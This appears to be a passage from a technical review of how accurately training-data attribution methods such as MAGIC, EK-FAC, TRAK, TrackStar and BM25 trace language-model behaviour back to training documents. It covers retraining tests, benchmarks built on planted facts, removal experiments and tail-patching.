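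MAGIC broke down numerically over the full run of the smaller model. The size of the running metagradient grew by 0.4% to 0.5% with each step back through training, which compounds to a factor of more than 10⁵⁰ over 30,518 steps. Standard single-precision numbers only go up to about 10³⁸, so nearly 45% of the scores came out as infinite or undefined.

Lee and colleagues then capped the size of the running metagradient at each step. All the scores became finite, but the LDS was only 0.217 with one seed and 0.168 with another. They describe this as near chance, and neither figure differs significantly from zero. However, each was calculated from only 12 retraining subsets, so either is consistent with a true value anywhere from about −0.4 to 0.7. The results show that full-run attribution was far less accurate than in fine-tuning, but the scores may still have had some predictive value.

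Short windows worked much better. Lee and colleagues continued training the 152-million-parameter model for 100 steps from each of four checkpoints and attributed the result only to the text in those steps. They divided the text into 512-token blocks. For each window, they drew 48 random subsets, each omitting 1% of the blocks, and retrained on each subset from the same checkpoint in the same order. The median LDS was about 0.99 in three windows and 0.86 in the fourth, where the model was just beginning to solve the problems. On two windows of this size, gradient similarity reached only 0.21 and 0.13 against the same retrained models. Lee and colleagues also planned to test SOURCE and TrackStar, but neither produced scores within their computing budget.

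Accuracy fell quickly as windows got longer. In the 86-million-parameter model, with 256 blocks per step, the LDS was 0.57 to 0.94 for windows of 100 steps, 0.28 for 200 steps and −0.08 for 400. The LDS was also lower with smaller batches. Batch size and number of steps changed together in parts of the experiment, so Lee and colleagues don't single out either as the main cause.

A high linear datamodeling score (LDS) for a 100-step window means only that the attribution scores accurately predict how the text in those steps affected the model at the end of the window. Later training could weaken or reverse the effect. The 152-million-parameter model trained for 91,553 steps, so the window is about a thousandth of the run.

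A block's helpfulness ranking in one run also barely predicted its ranking in another. Lee and colleagues scored identical blocks in windows that differed only in batch size, optimizer or a numerical setting, and correlations between the rankings ranged from −0.01 to 0.09. Correlations between rankings from different seeds ranged from 0.00 to 0.08.

Averaging MAGIC's scores over runs, as Ilyas and Engstrom suggest, would take a lot of compute if the rankings from any two runs correlated at 0.05. By a standard formula for the reliability of averages, the scores from one run would then correlate at only about 0.22 with the average over all possible runs. Raising that correlation to 0.9 would require averaging around 80 runs, each with its own metagradient for every query.

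Results for whole formats were more stable. Worked examples and single arithmetic facts were 2.1 to 2.6 times as common among both the most helpful and the most harmful 5% of blocks as in the whole corpus, and similar patterns appeared across seeds and settings. Retraining without the worked examples also eliminated the skill. Claims about a type of text may therefore hold across runs of the same training recipe, even when claims about individual passages hold only for one run. But a format's high share of both extremes means its blocks had large effects in both directions, which doesn't show that the format helped overall.

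### Why errors build up along a training run

Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, examined the errors of methods that follow the training steps. In a stricter test than LDS, they left out one document at a single step, kept the rest of the run the same, and compared the predicted and actual changes in loss.

For plain gradient descent, the predicted effect of leaving out document z at step s of a run with T steps is

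η<sub>s</sub> ∇L(q)ᵀ (I − η<sub>T−1</sub>H<sub>T−1</sub>) … (I − η<sub>s+1</sub>H<sub>s+1</sub>) ∇L(z)

Here η is the learning rate, H is the Hessian of the loss on each step's batch, and I is the identity matrix. Skipping z shifts the parameters by η<sub>s</sub>∇L(z) relative to the original run. Each factor in brackets gives the effect of one later training step on that shift, and multiplying the result by the gradient on the left gives the change in the query's loss. Later steps shrink the shift along directions where the loss curves gently upwards and enlarge it where the loss curves downwards. Repeated enlargement over thousands of steps can produce the kind of exponential growth that Lee and colleagues observed.

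Deng and colleagues found that the largest avoidable error came from using this formula on models trained with a different optimizer from the one it assumes. Methods such as TracIn assume plain gradient descent, but developers usually train language models with AdamW, a variant of Adam. Deng and colleagues derived a version of the formula that follows AdamW's running averages, and it was more accurate in every setting they tried. The table gives the rank correlation between predicted and actual effects for the language models.

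| Model and data | Learning rate | Formula for AdamW | Formula for plain gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, WikiText-2 | 0.00001 | 0.842 | 0.480 |
| GPT-2, WikiText-2 | 0.0001 | 0.734 | 0.372 |
| Llama 3.2-1B, Alpaca instructions | 0.0000005 | 0.665 | 0.330 |
| Llama 3.2-1B, Alpaca instructions | 0.000006 | 0.276 | 0.156 |

Most of the remaining error came from treating the effect of each training step as linear. This error grows with the learning rate, because larger steps move the parameters further from the point where the approximation holds. It also grows with the number of steps that follow the document, because each step adds some error. Rounding and hardware differences contributed little.

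Deng and colleagues also derived a way to estimate the error in each document's score without retraining. On small image classifiers, the estimates had a rank correlation of 0.83 to 0.89 with the actual errors. If this holds for language models, the estimates could show which scores are least trustworthy.

Deng and colleagues did not test MAGIC. It follows the actual optimizer, so the mismatch with AdamW doesn't affect it, but it still relies on linear extrapolation. Its decline over longer windows fits the pattern they found.

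### The missing test on pretraining

None of these experiments retrained Pythia or OLMo from scratch on different parts of their corpora. The most accurate results come from fine-tuning or short windows, and the only test on a full pretraining run, of a model with 86 million parameters, mostly failed. When Kreer and colleagues applied their method to larger Pythia models, they judged retraining too expensive and compared only running time and memory.

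Fine-tuning is probably an easier case than pretraining. It usually involves a low learning rate and relatively few steps, and Deng and colleagues found the smallest errors under those conditions. All the retrained models also start from the same pretrained parameters, so they have less room to diverge. Pythia's pretraining started from random parameters and took 143,000 steps. An LDS measured on fine-tuned GPT-2 therefore doesn't show how accurate the same method would be for Pythia's pretraining, and is more likely to overstate that accuracy than understate it.

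A full test is feasible for the smallest models. If compute is proportional to parameters times tokens, training Pythia-14M on 100 random halves of its data would take about 6% of the compute used to train Pythia-12B. Doing the same with Pythia-160M would take about two thirds. These estimates assume one seed per subset and exclude the compute needed to calculate the attribution scores.

For larger models, researchers could combine the short-window test with the published training record. For example, they could continue training the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model from a checkpoint for 100 steps, using the released optimizer state and data order but leaving out a random 1% of the documents. Forty-eight such runs would take 4,800 training steps, about 3% of the original run, and would measure LDS on actual pretraining text at a realistic learning rate.

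## Planting or removing known information

The linear datamodeling score tests the summed scores of many documents, so it can't show whether a method found the particular documents a model learned something from. To test that, researchers need a behaviour whose source they already know. They can plant invented facts in the training data, so that a correct answer can only come from the planted documents. Or they can remove all text with some property from a corpus, retrain, and see what the new model fails to learn.

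### From real facts to invented ones

In 2022, Akyürek and colleagues built FTRACE-TREX, an early test of fact tracing. They fine-tuned the language model mT5 on sentences from Wikipedia abstracts and linked each factual query to the training examples that state its answer. Attribution methods then had to find those examples. BM25 did this better than TracIn, as Sindlinger and colleagues recount.

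Real facts don't provide certain ground truth, because a model may have learned them in pretraining, and other sentences can hint at the same answer. The Controlled Attribution Benchmark, which *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* introduced in October 2026, therefore uses facts that exist nowhere else. Its developers fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B, an open-weight model with 4 billion parameters, on two kinds of invented facts using LoRA, which leaves the original parameters fixed and trains small matrices added to them.

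In the Function Bindings task, each fact is a function that returns the same answer for every input. The developers added new tokens to the model's vocabulary for the functions and their answers, so pretraining can't have taught the model anything about them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the documents in seven styles, including tutorials, cheat sheets and software tests. A typical document explains that f7 returns v7 and gives a few examples. The queries have the form "The output of f7(67) is". The developers kept this wording and the range of inputs out of the documents, so the model has to apply the fact instead of repeating a sentence it has seen.

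In Routing Rules, each fact is a rule for sending items at a depot to one of two queues, Cedar or Birch. For example, a suitcase with a red strap goes to Birch whether or not it is torn, heavy or locked. Each document states one rule and lists eight worked cases. The queries use different nouns ("valise" instead of "suitcase") and combinations of properties that don't appear in any of the documents.

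N documents state each fact, and the benchmark measures Recall@N, the share of those N documents that a method ranks in its top N. If five documents state a fact and three of them are in the top five, Recall@5 is 0.6. With 50 facts, a random ranking would score 0.02 for any N.

### Repetition and look-alike documents

The developers varied N and added distractors to some versions of Function Bindings. A distractor is a single line worded exactly like a query but about another function, such as "The output of g7(12) is v7". There is one distractor for every real document, which halves the random score to 0.01.

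| Method | Functions, N = 1 | Functions, N = 10 | Functions, N = 50 | Functions with distractors, N = 50 | Routing rules, N = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRAK | 0.88 | 0.24 | 0.07 | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| TRAK, wider projection | 0.97 | 0.84 | 0.51 | 0.00 | 0.11 |
| EK-FAC | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.45 | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| TrackStar | 0.22 | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.03 | 0.11 |
| SOURCE | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.02 | 0.07 |
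| BM25 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.89 | 1.00 |

TRAK's recall fell from about 0.9 to below 0.1 as the number of documents per fact rose from 1 to 50. Much of that drop occurs because standard TRAK compresses each gradient to 4,000 numbers. With 126,976 numbers, recall fell only to 0.51.

The rest may not be due to repetition alone, because the pool also grew with N, from 50 documents to 2,500. The developers kept training at about 1,000 steps, so the model trained on each document 200 times when N was 1 but four times when N was 50. One of 50 documents that state the same fact, seen four times, probably changed the model much less than a sole source seen 200 times. If so, the scores should be lower and harder to tell from noise, even for an accurate method. The number of facts mattered less overall, although EK-FAC's recall with ten documents per fact fell from 0.67 to 0.22 when the developers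 doubled the facts to 100.

Distractors lowered the recall of every gradient-based method to 0.23 or less at every N. Document length explains part of this apparent bias toward surface resemblance. The standard scores average over tokens, so one relevant token affects the score of a distractor, which has about 12 tokens, far more than that of a real document, which has about 240. When the developers summed EK-FAC's token scores instead of averaging them, its mean recall with distractors rose from 0.06 to 0.44.

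The distractors are also of doubtful irrelevance. The one about g7 ends in v7, the correct answer to the query about f7, so it trains the model to produce that answer after nearly the same words. A method that ranks it highly may have found a real effect. As a group, the distractors didn't help the models. Those trained without them answered every question correctly from N = 5 upwards, while those trained with them averaged between 78% and 99%. But these results are weak evidence of how a single distractor affects the one answer it shares.

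BM25 did so well because the name of the function appears in both the query and all the documents about it. In Routing Rules, the query and the documents likewise share the words for an item's properties. The developers acknowledge this and ask for future datasets without the shortcut. A method can get a perfect score on this benchmark without using any information about the model. A low score is more informative, because the method must have missed documents from which the model certainly learned the fact.

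### Why well-learned tokens drop out of the score

The developers traced much of the failure to the loss function. Let p be the probability that the model gives to the token that actually comes next. Language models train on the cross-entropy loss:

L<sub>CE</sub> = −log p

The alternative is the negative log-odds, which compares p with the probability of all other tokens together:

L<sub>LO</sub> = −log(p / (1 − p)) = −log p + log(1 − p)

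The derivatives of the two losses with respect to p are

- cross-entropy: −1/p
- negative log-odds: −1/p − 1/(1 − p) = −1 / (p(1 − p))

The first is 1 − p times the second. By the chain rule, the gradient of either loss with respect to the parameters is its derivative with respect to p, multiplied by the gradient of p. The same relation therefore holds for the gradients:

∇L<sub>CE</sub> = (1 − p) ∇L<sub>LO</sub>

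The cross-entropy and log-odds gradients point in the same direction and differ only in size. For a token that the model predicts with a probability of 0.5, the cross-entropy gradient is half as large as the log-odds gradient. At 0.99, it is a hundredth as large. When a model has learned from many repetitions that f7 returns v7, it predicts v7 with near certainty wherever a document states this fact. Cross-entropy then gives almost no weight to the token that carries the fact, so nearly all of the document's score comes from words that the model still predicts poorly.

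The same factor explains TRAK's collapse on distractors. TRAK already uses log-odds gradients, but then multiplies each document's score by 1 minus the average probability of the document's tokens. In the models with distractors, this factor was 0.007 to 0.009 for the real documents, which the models had memorised, and 0.17 to 0.20 for the distractors, so each distractor got roughly 20 to 30 times the weight of a real document. Removing the factor raised the mean recall of TRAK with the wider projection from 0.00 to 0.40.

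The developers changed the other methods by computing the gradients with log-odds and by scoring each document by its ten highest-scoring tokens instead of the average of all its tokens. For plain gradient similarity on one model with distractors, log-odds alone raised recall from 0.01 to 0.35, the choice of tokens alone raised it to 0.30, and both together raised it to 1.00. The next table gives averages over different values of N, before and after both changes.

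| Method | Functions | Functions with distractors | Routing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient similarity | 0.07 → 1.00 | 0.00 → 0.99 | 0.04 → 0.31 |
| EK-FAC | 0.59 → 1.00 | 0.06 → 1.00 | 0.19 → 0.55 |
| TrackStar | 0.14 → 0.96 | 0.03 → 0.13 | 0.07 → 0.32 |

Six methods gained between 35 points (TrackStar) and 72 points (gradient similarity), averaged over all versions of the tasks. Routing Rules stayed difficult, probably because the evidence for a rule is spread over more tokens. TrackStar's weakness with distractors may come from scaling all gradients to equal length, which favours short texts, but the developers haven't confirmed this.

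These gains are in retrieval and may not be gains in attribution. The models were trained on cross-entropy, so the cross-entropy gradient is the correct one for estimating how a small change in a document's weight would affect the finished model. Log-odds scores don't estimate that effect. They could still be a better guide to a document's effect over the whole of training, since the token v7 did have a large gradient when the model first trained on it. Only removing documents and retraining can show whether they are.

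### When documents that state a fact hardly matter

*Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* includes such a test on FTRACE-TREX. The researchers fine-tuned a 300-million-parameter mT5 on 1.56 million training examples and picked 50 facts that it learned during fine-tuning. Using each method, they ranked all the examples for each fact, removed the 11,522 highest-ranked examples, and retrained the model. The dataset lists the same number of examples as stating one of the 50 facts. Models retrained with nothing removed answered 86% of the 50 facts correctly, and the table gives the drop from that figure in percentage points.

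| Examples removed | Drop, original score | Drop, log-odds score | Share of the listed examples removed, original → log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRAK's top-ranked | 8 | 40 | 13% → 24% |
| EK-FAC's top-ranked | 30 | 44 | 17% → 27% |
| Gradient similarity's top-ranked | 7 | 22 | 8% → 17% |
| BM25's top-ranked | 15 | (does not apply) | 76% |
| All examples listed as stating the facts | 9 | (does not apply) | 100% |

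The examples identified by the log-odds scores had a much larger effect on the retrained models, by margins well above the standard errors of two to four points. This is good evidence that the change improves attribution as well as retrieval. Using only the top ten tokens made little further difference here, so that part of the correction may work better for the invented facts than for real ones.

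The bottom row is more surprising, because removing every example that states one of the facts lowered the score by only nine points, less than a quarter of the effect of removing the examples TRAK chose under log-odds. The models must have got most of these answers from somewhere else, such as related sentences or what mT5 had learned in pretraining. A benchmark that counts only the listed examples as correct would rank BM25 far above EK-FAC, but the retraining test reverses that order by a wide margin. This may be one reason why BM25 beats EK-FAC on some benchmarks and loses to it on others, such as DATE-LM.

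The log-odds selections also lowered accuracy by 8 to 15 points on facts outside the 50 that had the same relations, such as other people's birthplaces, but hardly changed it for other relations. The top-ranked examples evidently included some that taught the model how to answer a whole type of question. These examples contributed to the 50 answers but would not help someone looking for the source of one particular fact.

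The same could happen with invented facts. In Function Bindings, the model learns from all the documents together that functions return constant answers, so a document about f8 may well help it answer a query about f7. The benchmark counts attributing the answer to that document as an error.

### Look-alikes without the answer

FakeWiki, a benchmark that *DataDignity* introduced in May 2026, makes the look-alikes harder to recognise. Three language models wrote its 3,537 encyclopedia articles about people, places and concepts that don't exist. Each article comes with paraphrases, texts that place the same facts in a new setting, and "anti-documents", which keep the subject, the names and much of the wording but delete or change the facts needed to answer the benchmark's questions. The Microsoft researchers trained nine chat models further on this text for three passes, then asked them five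 short questions per article.

They asked the questions plainly and in four disguised forms, for example inside a role-play or surrounded by irrelevant text. Recall@10 here is the share of answers for which any valid version of the source article appears in the top ten. On average, the best of eleven text-search methods reached 37.3%, and ScoringModel, a small network trained on pairs of answers and source documents, reached 52.2%. For plain questions the figures were 55.7% and 77.2%, but for indirectly worded ones they were 12.0% and 17.7%.

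FakeWiki has been used only in a limited way to test attribution in the sense of influence. The comparison includes no influence function, and ScoringModel learns which documents match which answers without estimating what would happen if a document were missing. *DataDignity* warns against reading a high rank as a causal claim. The continued training used the articles and their variants, apparently including the anti-documents, so a model may have learned an article's subject partly from its anti-documents. An influence function that ranked an anti-document highly would therefore not necessarily be wrong.

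The results also don't show that keyword search fails once the shortcuts are gone. The researchers didn't test BM25 and instead used MinHash as their keyword baseline. MinHash estimates what fraction of two texts' combined wording appears in both. That fraction is always small for a short answer and a full article, and MinHash found almost nothing even for plain questions.

### How unlike pretraining a planted fact is

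Planting facts lets researchers know which documents a model learned them from, but the model learns them in an unusual way. The models in the Controlled Attribution Benchmark read a small set of documents between four and 200 times, which damaged them. On a short sample of ordinary English, their perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text, was usually two to seven times that of the original model, and 188 times in the version with one document per fact and distractors. With ten documents per fact, scores on MMLU-Pro, a general knowledge and reasoning test, fell from 49.5% to between 19.7% and 33.9%.

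A model trained this way may store a new fact differently from a model whose training data included it only a few times among billions of other sentences. Cross-entropy gradients also vanish because the model is very confident in the planted answers, so the log-odds correction may help less with facts that a model has learned only weakly. The results on FTRACE-TREX partly ease these concerns, but they also come from fine-tuning.

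In Function Bindings, fine-tuning adjusted both the LoRA matrices and the vectors that represent the new function and answer tokens, but the attribution methods used only the LoRA matrices. If the link between f7 and v7 lies partly in the token vectors, the methods used an incomplete record of what the documents changed.

Researchers can avoid most of these problems by planting facts during pretraining. The training data for Wei and colleagues' Hubble models, for example, already includes randomly inserted biographies. Testing attribution on such models would require no new pretraining and would show whether methods can find a handful of planted documents that appeared once or a few times in training. But the candidate pool would be far larger than the few thousand documents in these benchmarks, so scoring would take much more compute.

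### Taking a property out of the corpus

Removal works with natural text and full pretraining. Sindlinger and colleagues used it in November 2026 for facts and for four points of English grammar. They trained GPT-2 models on up to 5.6 billion tokens of Common Corpus, and another on 4.8 billion tokens of Wikipedia. For each property, they compared a model trained on the full corpus with one trained without the sentences that had the property. Both models started from the same parameters. They kept only the queries that the full model got right and the filtered model got wrong. They then ranked a sample of 5 million sentences from the full corpus and counted how many of the top ten had the property.

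A query is a pair of sentences that differ only in the property being tested, such as "The boy hurt himself" and "The boy hurt herself". A model gets it right if it gives the correct sentence the higher probability. A training sentence's attribution score was its score for the correct version minus its score for the incorrect one. Subtracting cancels the effect of what the two versions share, such as the words "The boy hurt".

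They tested gradient similarity, TrackStar and K-FAC, a simpler relative of EK-FAC. The table gives the accuracy of the larger models and, for whichever of the three methods did best, the share of the top ten sentences that had the property.

| Property | Correct and incorrect example | Accuracy, full → filtered | Best influence method, top ten | BM25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existential "there" | There are few cars / There are all cars | 98% → 91% | 86% | Lower |
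| Words like "anymore" that need a negative | I'm not playing anymore / I'm playing anymore | 86% → 54% | 51% | Lower |
| Word order after "which" | Which girls ran? / Which ran girls? | 59% → 45% | 50% | About the same |
| Reflexives | The boy hurt himself / The boy hurt herself | 75% → 50% | 30% | 100% |
| Facts, Common Corpus | Paris is in France / Paris is in Germany | 19% → 15% | 35% | Lower |
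| Facts, Wikipedia | As above | 21% → 17% | 26% | Lower |

K-FAC performed best on all four points of grammar, and TrackStar performed best on facts. Gradient similarity was usually the weakest. Even 26% is far better than chance, because only a tiny share of the 5 million sentences mention both names in a given fact.

BM25 gets a perfect score on reflexives because of how the test is built. When the two versions of a query differ only in "himself" and "herself", subtracting one BM25 score from the other amounts to searching for the word "himself". The filter also identified reflexives by looking for these words, so every hit counts as correct. On facts, the subtraction hurts BM25. "Paris is in France" minus "Paris is in Germany" reduces to a search for "France", and most sentences about France don't mention Paris. BM25 did much better when Sindlinger and colleagues ranked sentences using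 only the correct version.

That simpler ranking is also the realistic one, because someone investigating a model's output usually has no matching incorrect version. The influence methods did about equally well without it on existential "there", word order and facts, but considerably worse on reflexives and words like "anymore". The figures in the table therefore overstate how well the methods would work in practice.

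### Did the removed text teach the property?

Comparing the two models is the most valuable part of this design because it checks the ground truth instead of assuming it. The check works better for some properties than for others. For existential "there", 69 of 1,000 queries went from right to wrong when the text was missing and only one went from wrong to right, so those 69 changes are almost certainly due to the filtering. For the Wikipedia facts, 261 went from right to wrong, but 158 went the other way.

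Sindlinger and colleagues attribute these reversals to interference between answer options. For example, the unfiltered model picks Warsaw as the capital of the Czech Republic, while the filtered model, trained without sentences about Warsaw, picks Prague. Chance is another likely cause. They trained each model only once and shuffled the two corpora independently, and the PolyPythias runs show that models trained on the same text often differ in which questions they get right. If chance produced most of the 158 reversals, it probably also produced a similar number of the 261 supposedly attributable facts. Those facts may not depend on any particular set of sentences, in which case low precision on them would not reflect a flaw in the attribution method.

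They did test a stricter definition of learning, which required a larger gap in probability between right and wrong answers. Precision was still higher for learned queries than for the others in nearly every case, so the selection captures a real distinction, but the difference in precision was small for reflexives and word order. Training several pairs of models and keeping only the queries that change consistently would be a firmer test.

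The filters were also imperfect. In a hand-checked sample, the filter for existential "there" caught 78% of the relevant sentences and the filter for word order caught 62%, so the filtered models still trained on some examples of each property. This may be why accuracy on existential "there" hardly fell, since the models learned it easily even from little text. The word-order filter's precision was also 62%, so over a third of the sentences it removed didn't have the property. Some of the hits behind the 50% in the table are presumably false positives too.

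Facts are also hard to isolate when they involve common names. When a sentence contained just one of the two names, Sindlinger and colleagues removed it only if that name appeared in fewer than 30,000 sentences, because removing every sentence about France, for example, would have changed the corpus too much. A good deal of relevant text must therefore have stayed in for common names.

### Sentences that help without having the property

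Most of K-FAC's highly ranked sentences that lacked the grammatical property were still related to it. For instance, "The boy hurt his knee" has no reflexive, but it links "boy" to a masculine pronoun, which could help a model choose "himself". The test counts such sentences as misses, so the precision figures are not error rates, and a method with lower precision could be more accurate.

Sindlinger and colleagues summarise several tests of whether such indirect evidence teaches grammar. In 2024, Misra and Mahowald removed phrases like "a beautiful five days" from a corpus and found that models still learned to accept them from related constructions. That same year, Oba and colleagues planted invented words in the training text. Their models learned how to use a word with reflexives from direct examples but not from indirect ones.

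The most relevant experiment for attribution is by Dai and colleagues in 2026. For 15 points of grammar, they used influence functions to find sentences that help the model but lack the property being tested, removed them, and retrained. Accuracy fell more than when they removed the same number of sentences at random, so at least some of the sentences that a precision test marks as wrong do influence the model. The removal design could also include this procedure, by removing the top-ranked sentences that lack the property and checking whether the model gets worse. This would take little extra analysis, but each selection would require a new training run.

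### Deleting the documents with the highest scores

A person who wants to change a model's behaviour may care only whether deleting the top-ranked documents works, not whether those documents have a recognisable property. Matlin and colleagues describe a 2025 experiment in which Coalson and colleagues tried this with toxic language. Coalson's group trained a 160-million-parameter model with the Pythia architecture on 1 billion tokens of web text, then used EK-FAC to score every document for its influence on toxic outputs.

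Deleting the top-ranked 10% of documents and retraining reduced toxicity by at most 10%. Deleting half of the documents reduced it by 33%, but perplexity got 21% worse and the score on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, fell by 13%. Part of the 33% reduction may have occurred because the model was less capable.

The scores had some value, but Coalson and colleagues had applied them to units that were too large. High document scores came from three sources: common function words that also appeared in the toxic queries, single odd tokens in harmless text, and passages that really were toxic. Summing the scores over a whole document mixed the three. This resembles the dilution in the Controlled Attribution Benchmark, where hundreds of other tokens obscured the few important ones.

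Coalson and colleagues then scored individual tokens. They subtracted each token's influence on non-toxic text to remove the effect of function words, then looked for clusters of the highest-scoring tokens, ignoring isolated ones. This selected about 2% of all tokens. Penalising the model during training for predicting these tokens reduced toxicity by a factor of 4 to 10 and left fluency about the same. A selection made with the 160-million-parameter model also worked for models with up to 1 billion parameters.

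The failed deletion is therefore strong evidence against using influence functions to discard whole documents, but only weak evidence against influence functions themselves. The second attempt succeeded, but penalising a token is a stronger intervention than leaving it out, because it teaches the model to avoid the token, so the result doesn't show that those 2% of tokens had caused the toxicity. Matlin and colleagues also point out that the larger models were trained on the same slice of web text, with the same tokens marked. It remains open whether the approach would work on another corpus or outperform an ordinary toxicity filter, which takes far less compute.

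## Checks used when retraining is too expensive

Planting or removing information still requires training at least one extra model, and measuring LDS requires dozens or hundreds. Vary and colleagues reduced that number, but even one more pretraining run is too expensive for some researchers. Those who study full-size models therefore use checks that require no retraining.

| Check | What goes in | What researchers measure | What a good result supports |
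|---|---|---|---|
| Tail-patching | The finished model and the top-ranked documents | The change in an answer's probability after one more training step | Reading these documents now would make the answer more likely |
| Agreement between methods | Two methods' scores for the same documents and queries | How similar the scores are | Neither method has a large error that the other lacks |
| Usefulness for a task | Scores, and a job such as finding toxic examples | Success at the job | The method is good at this job |

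### One more training step

Chang and colleagues compared TrackStar with BM25 using a one-step test they named tail-patching. They kept all the pretraining settings, took a separate training step on each of the top ten passages, and averaged the change in the correct answer's probability over 5,415 factual queries.

On C4, TrackStar did best on this test, although BM25 was better at finding passages that state the fact. The same happened in a second test with the 8-billion-parameter model, on 19.6 million sentences from Wikipedia abstracts. Recall@10 is the share of facts for which at least one of the top ten sentences stated the fact.

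| Method | Mean reciprocal rank | Recall@10 | Change in the answer's probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gecko (text embeddings) | 0.620 | 0.794 | +0.31% |
| BM25 | 0.592 | 0.773 | +0.41% |
| TrackStar | 0.365 | 0.496 | +0.90% |
| Gradient similarity, gradients scaled to equal length | 0.266 | 0.358 | +0.65% |
| Gradient similarity, unscaled | 0.064 | 0.114 | +0.35% |
| TRAK | 0.001 | 0.001 | −0.02% |

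Tail-patching favours gradient methods by design. A step of plain gradient descent on document z, with learning rate η, moves the parameters by −η∇L(z). The loss on query q then changes by approximately

−η ∇L(q)ᵀ∇L(z)

Apart from the factor −η, this is the gradient-similarity score. A gradient method therefore estimates almost exactly what tail-patching measures, while BM25 doesn't use the model at all. TrackStar's better tail-patching result shows that its compressed gradients keep useful information even when it searches hundreds of millions of passages.

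By the same reasoning, unscaled gradient similarity should do best, but it did much worse than the scaled version. On C4 the gap was even wider, at 0.04% for the unscaled version against 1.95% for the scaled one. Chang and colleagues also find this surprising and suggest that scaling removes noise. Another possible reason is that their optimizer, Adafactor, usually limits the size of each step, so a passage with a gradient ten times as large doesn't move the model ten times as far.

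A passage that taught the model a fact early in training can also fail the test, because the model may now predict the fact too well for another training step to change much. A passage that the model has never read can score very well. Tail-patching therefore can't replace the held-out control or a removal test.

### Scores that share only a name

Researchers have since changed the procedure, so results can't be compared between papers. *Learning to Weight Parameters for Training Data Attribution* (2025) trains on all the top-ranked documents as one batch and records the change in log-probability. *STRIDE* (2026), which covers pretraining runs for models with 286 million to 1.38 billion parameters, subtracts the change that random training examples produce. Every tail-patch test should include this random baseline, because a training step on almost any text changes the probability slightly.

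*LoRIF* treats repeated retraining as infeasible for two open models, OLMo 3 7B and Apertus 70B, and uses tail-patching instead. For each model, it uses 1,000 of the model's own responses as queries to search the fine-tuning data. On OLMo 3, LoRIF's best setting had a tail-patch score of 0.986%. LoGRA, which combines compressed gradients with an estimate of curvature, scored 0.546%, gradient similarity 0.411% and representation similarity 0.144%.

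Gradient similarity reached three quarters of LoGRA's score, whereas on GPT-2 its LDS was less than a fifth of LoGRA's. The two experiments used different models, data and amounts of compression, but one would expect this pattern if tail-patching overstates how well gradient similarity performs.

### A comparison with real retraining

Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, checked a tail-patch score against retraining from scratch. Their own attribution method, DABGO, works backwards from the query:

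1. Make two copies of the finished model.
2. Train one copy on the query for ten steps, and train the other for ten steps in the opposite direction, so that it unlearns the query.
3. Compute the loss of every training passage under both copies.
4. Rank the passages by the absolute difference between the two losses.

They trained two GPT-2-style models, one on 230 million tokens of Wikipedia abstracts and one on 2 million tokens of Project Gutenberg books. The queries were whole passages that the models had generated. For each query they took one training step on the top-ranked passages together and recorded the absolute change in the query's probability, as a percentage of its original value. These are the averages for the top ten passages:

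| Passages chosen by | Wikipedia model | Gutenberg model |
|---|---|---|
| Random draw | 8.8% | 50.0% |
| TrackStar | 8.9% | 56.2% |
| Gecko | 29.9% | 215.8% |
| BM25 | 57.0% | 103.0% |
| DABGO | 77.7% | 355.1% |

On Wikipedia, TrackStar did about as badly as a random draw and BM25 beat it easily, which reverses Chang and colleagues' result. Berdoz and colleagues left out the part of TrackStar that adapts to a type of query, but that is unlikely to be the main reason. Without it, TrackStar still scored 0.87% in Chang and colleagues' test on Wikipedia sentences, twice BM25's score. Berdoz and colleagues' much smaller models, longer queries and use of absolute scores are all more plausible explanations. With an absolute score, a passage that halves the probability of the query counts as much as one that raises it by half.

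Tail-patching, on which DABGO scores high, is also less independent of DABGO than it looks. DABGO takes gradient steps on the query and measures the effect on each passage, while tail-patching takes steps on the passages and measures the effect on the query. To a first approximation, both effects depend on how well the query's gradient aligns with the passage's, and both DABGO and this version of the test ignore the sign.

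The retraining experiment is therefore more convincing. For four Gutenberg queries, Berdoz and colleagues removed the 20, 50 or 100 top-ranked passages (0.1% to 0.6% of the training set) and trained a new model each time. Removing DABGO's passages raised the loss on the query more than removing those chosen by BM25, TrackStar or Gecko. They conclude that the tail-patch score is a meaningful substitute for retraining.

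Four queries are too few to support that conclusion. The two tests agreed on which of four methods was best, but unrelated tests would agree one time in four. Splitting the text into overlapping passages may also have helped DABGO. Each passage was 256 tokens long and started 128 tokens after the previous one, so almost every sentence appeared in two passages. Removing a single passage left its text in the training set as part of the neighbouring passages, so a method that picked neighbouring passages would have removed more text completely. A stronger test would use passages that don't overlap and many more queries, and report how well the two scores correlate across those queries.

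### When two methods agree

One check is whether two methods with different mathematics rank the same documents highly, although agreement does not prove that either is right. Kreer and colleagues compared their Bayesian influence functions with EK-FAC on Inception-v1, an image classifier. In three of the four examples they show, both methods ranked the same training image as the most influential. For a picture of a lemon, however, one method scored pictures of oranges as helpful and the other scored them as harmful.

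Agreement between these two methods is weak evidence because, to a first approximation, they estimate the same quantity. Let δ be the distance of one of the Bayesian method's random draws from the final parameters. For small δ, the document's loss changes by about ∇L(z)ᵀδ and the query's loss by about ∇L(q)ᵀδ. If the draws follow a bell curve that matches the shape of the loss, the covariance of δ is (H + γI)⁻¹, where γ sets how tightly the sampler keeps the draws near the final parameters. The covariance of the two losses, which is the Bayesian score apart from its sign, is then

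∇L(q)ᵀ (H + γI)⁻¹ ∇L(z)

The damped influence function and EK-FAC, which approximates it, both describe how the finished model would respond to small local changes. If that response differs from the result of training without a given document, both will be wrong in the same way.

Agreement between two methods can still rule out errors that only one of them would make, such as a software bug, too few random draws, or EK-FAC's simplified curvature. Disagreement is often more informative, because at least one method must be wrong about the effect both are meant to estimate.

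Kreer and colleagues also compared the running time and memory use of both methods across the Pythia suite, scoring 400 sequences from the Pile for 18 queries. For the largest models, the Bayesian method was about 100 times faster than EK-FAC and used the same amount of GPU memory. EK-FAC has to estimate the curvature before it can score anything. They estimated it on a million Pile sequences, and for Pythia-2.8B the results took up 41 GiB of disk.

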